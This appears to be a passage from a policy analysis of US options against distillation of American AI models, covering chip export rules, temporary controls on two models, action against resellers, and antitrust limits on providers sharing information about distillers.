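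American policy on this has been inconsistent. In January 2026, according to Just Security, the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Adding a laboratory to the Entity List could restore the presumption of refusal for that laboratory, but would not stop it from renting chips in Southeast Asia or setting up a new subsidiary. The government had suspended a rule extending the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries until November 2026, under a trade truce with China.

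The government has also tried limiting access to the models themselves. In June it imposed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it lifted on 30 June. The controls would probably have stopped distillation of both models, as Uren notes, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using them. Resellers make money by finding ways around milder restrictions. Action against the larger resellers, which Huizenga's bill would allow, could at least make access more expensive. It would be more suitable than action against the laboratories alone, because one reseller may serve several of them.

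Sharing information is the cheapest tool and meets the least opposition. But competing companies are wary of it because antitrust law forbids them to coordinate on prices or customers. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about the law was limiting exchanges about distillation. The Just Security article argues that narrow technical sharing would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will want to check each case, which is too slow when a distiller replaces banned accounts within hours.

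The government has addressed a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for a statement on distillation. IAPS proposes that the government study the legal barriers first.

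Under a broad exemption, every large provider could ban anyone that one of them flags, and a customer flagged by mistake would lose access to all the leading American models at once. The exemption should therefore cover technical signs, such as network addresses, payment patterns and the wording of suspicious prompts, and leave each company to make its own decision about an account. A customer banned by mistake could then still use a competitor while appealing.
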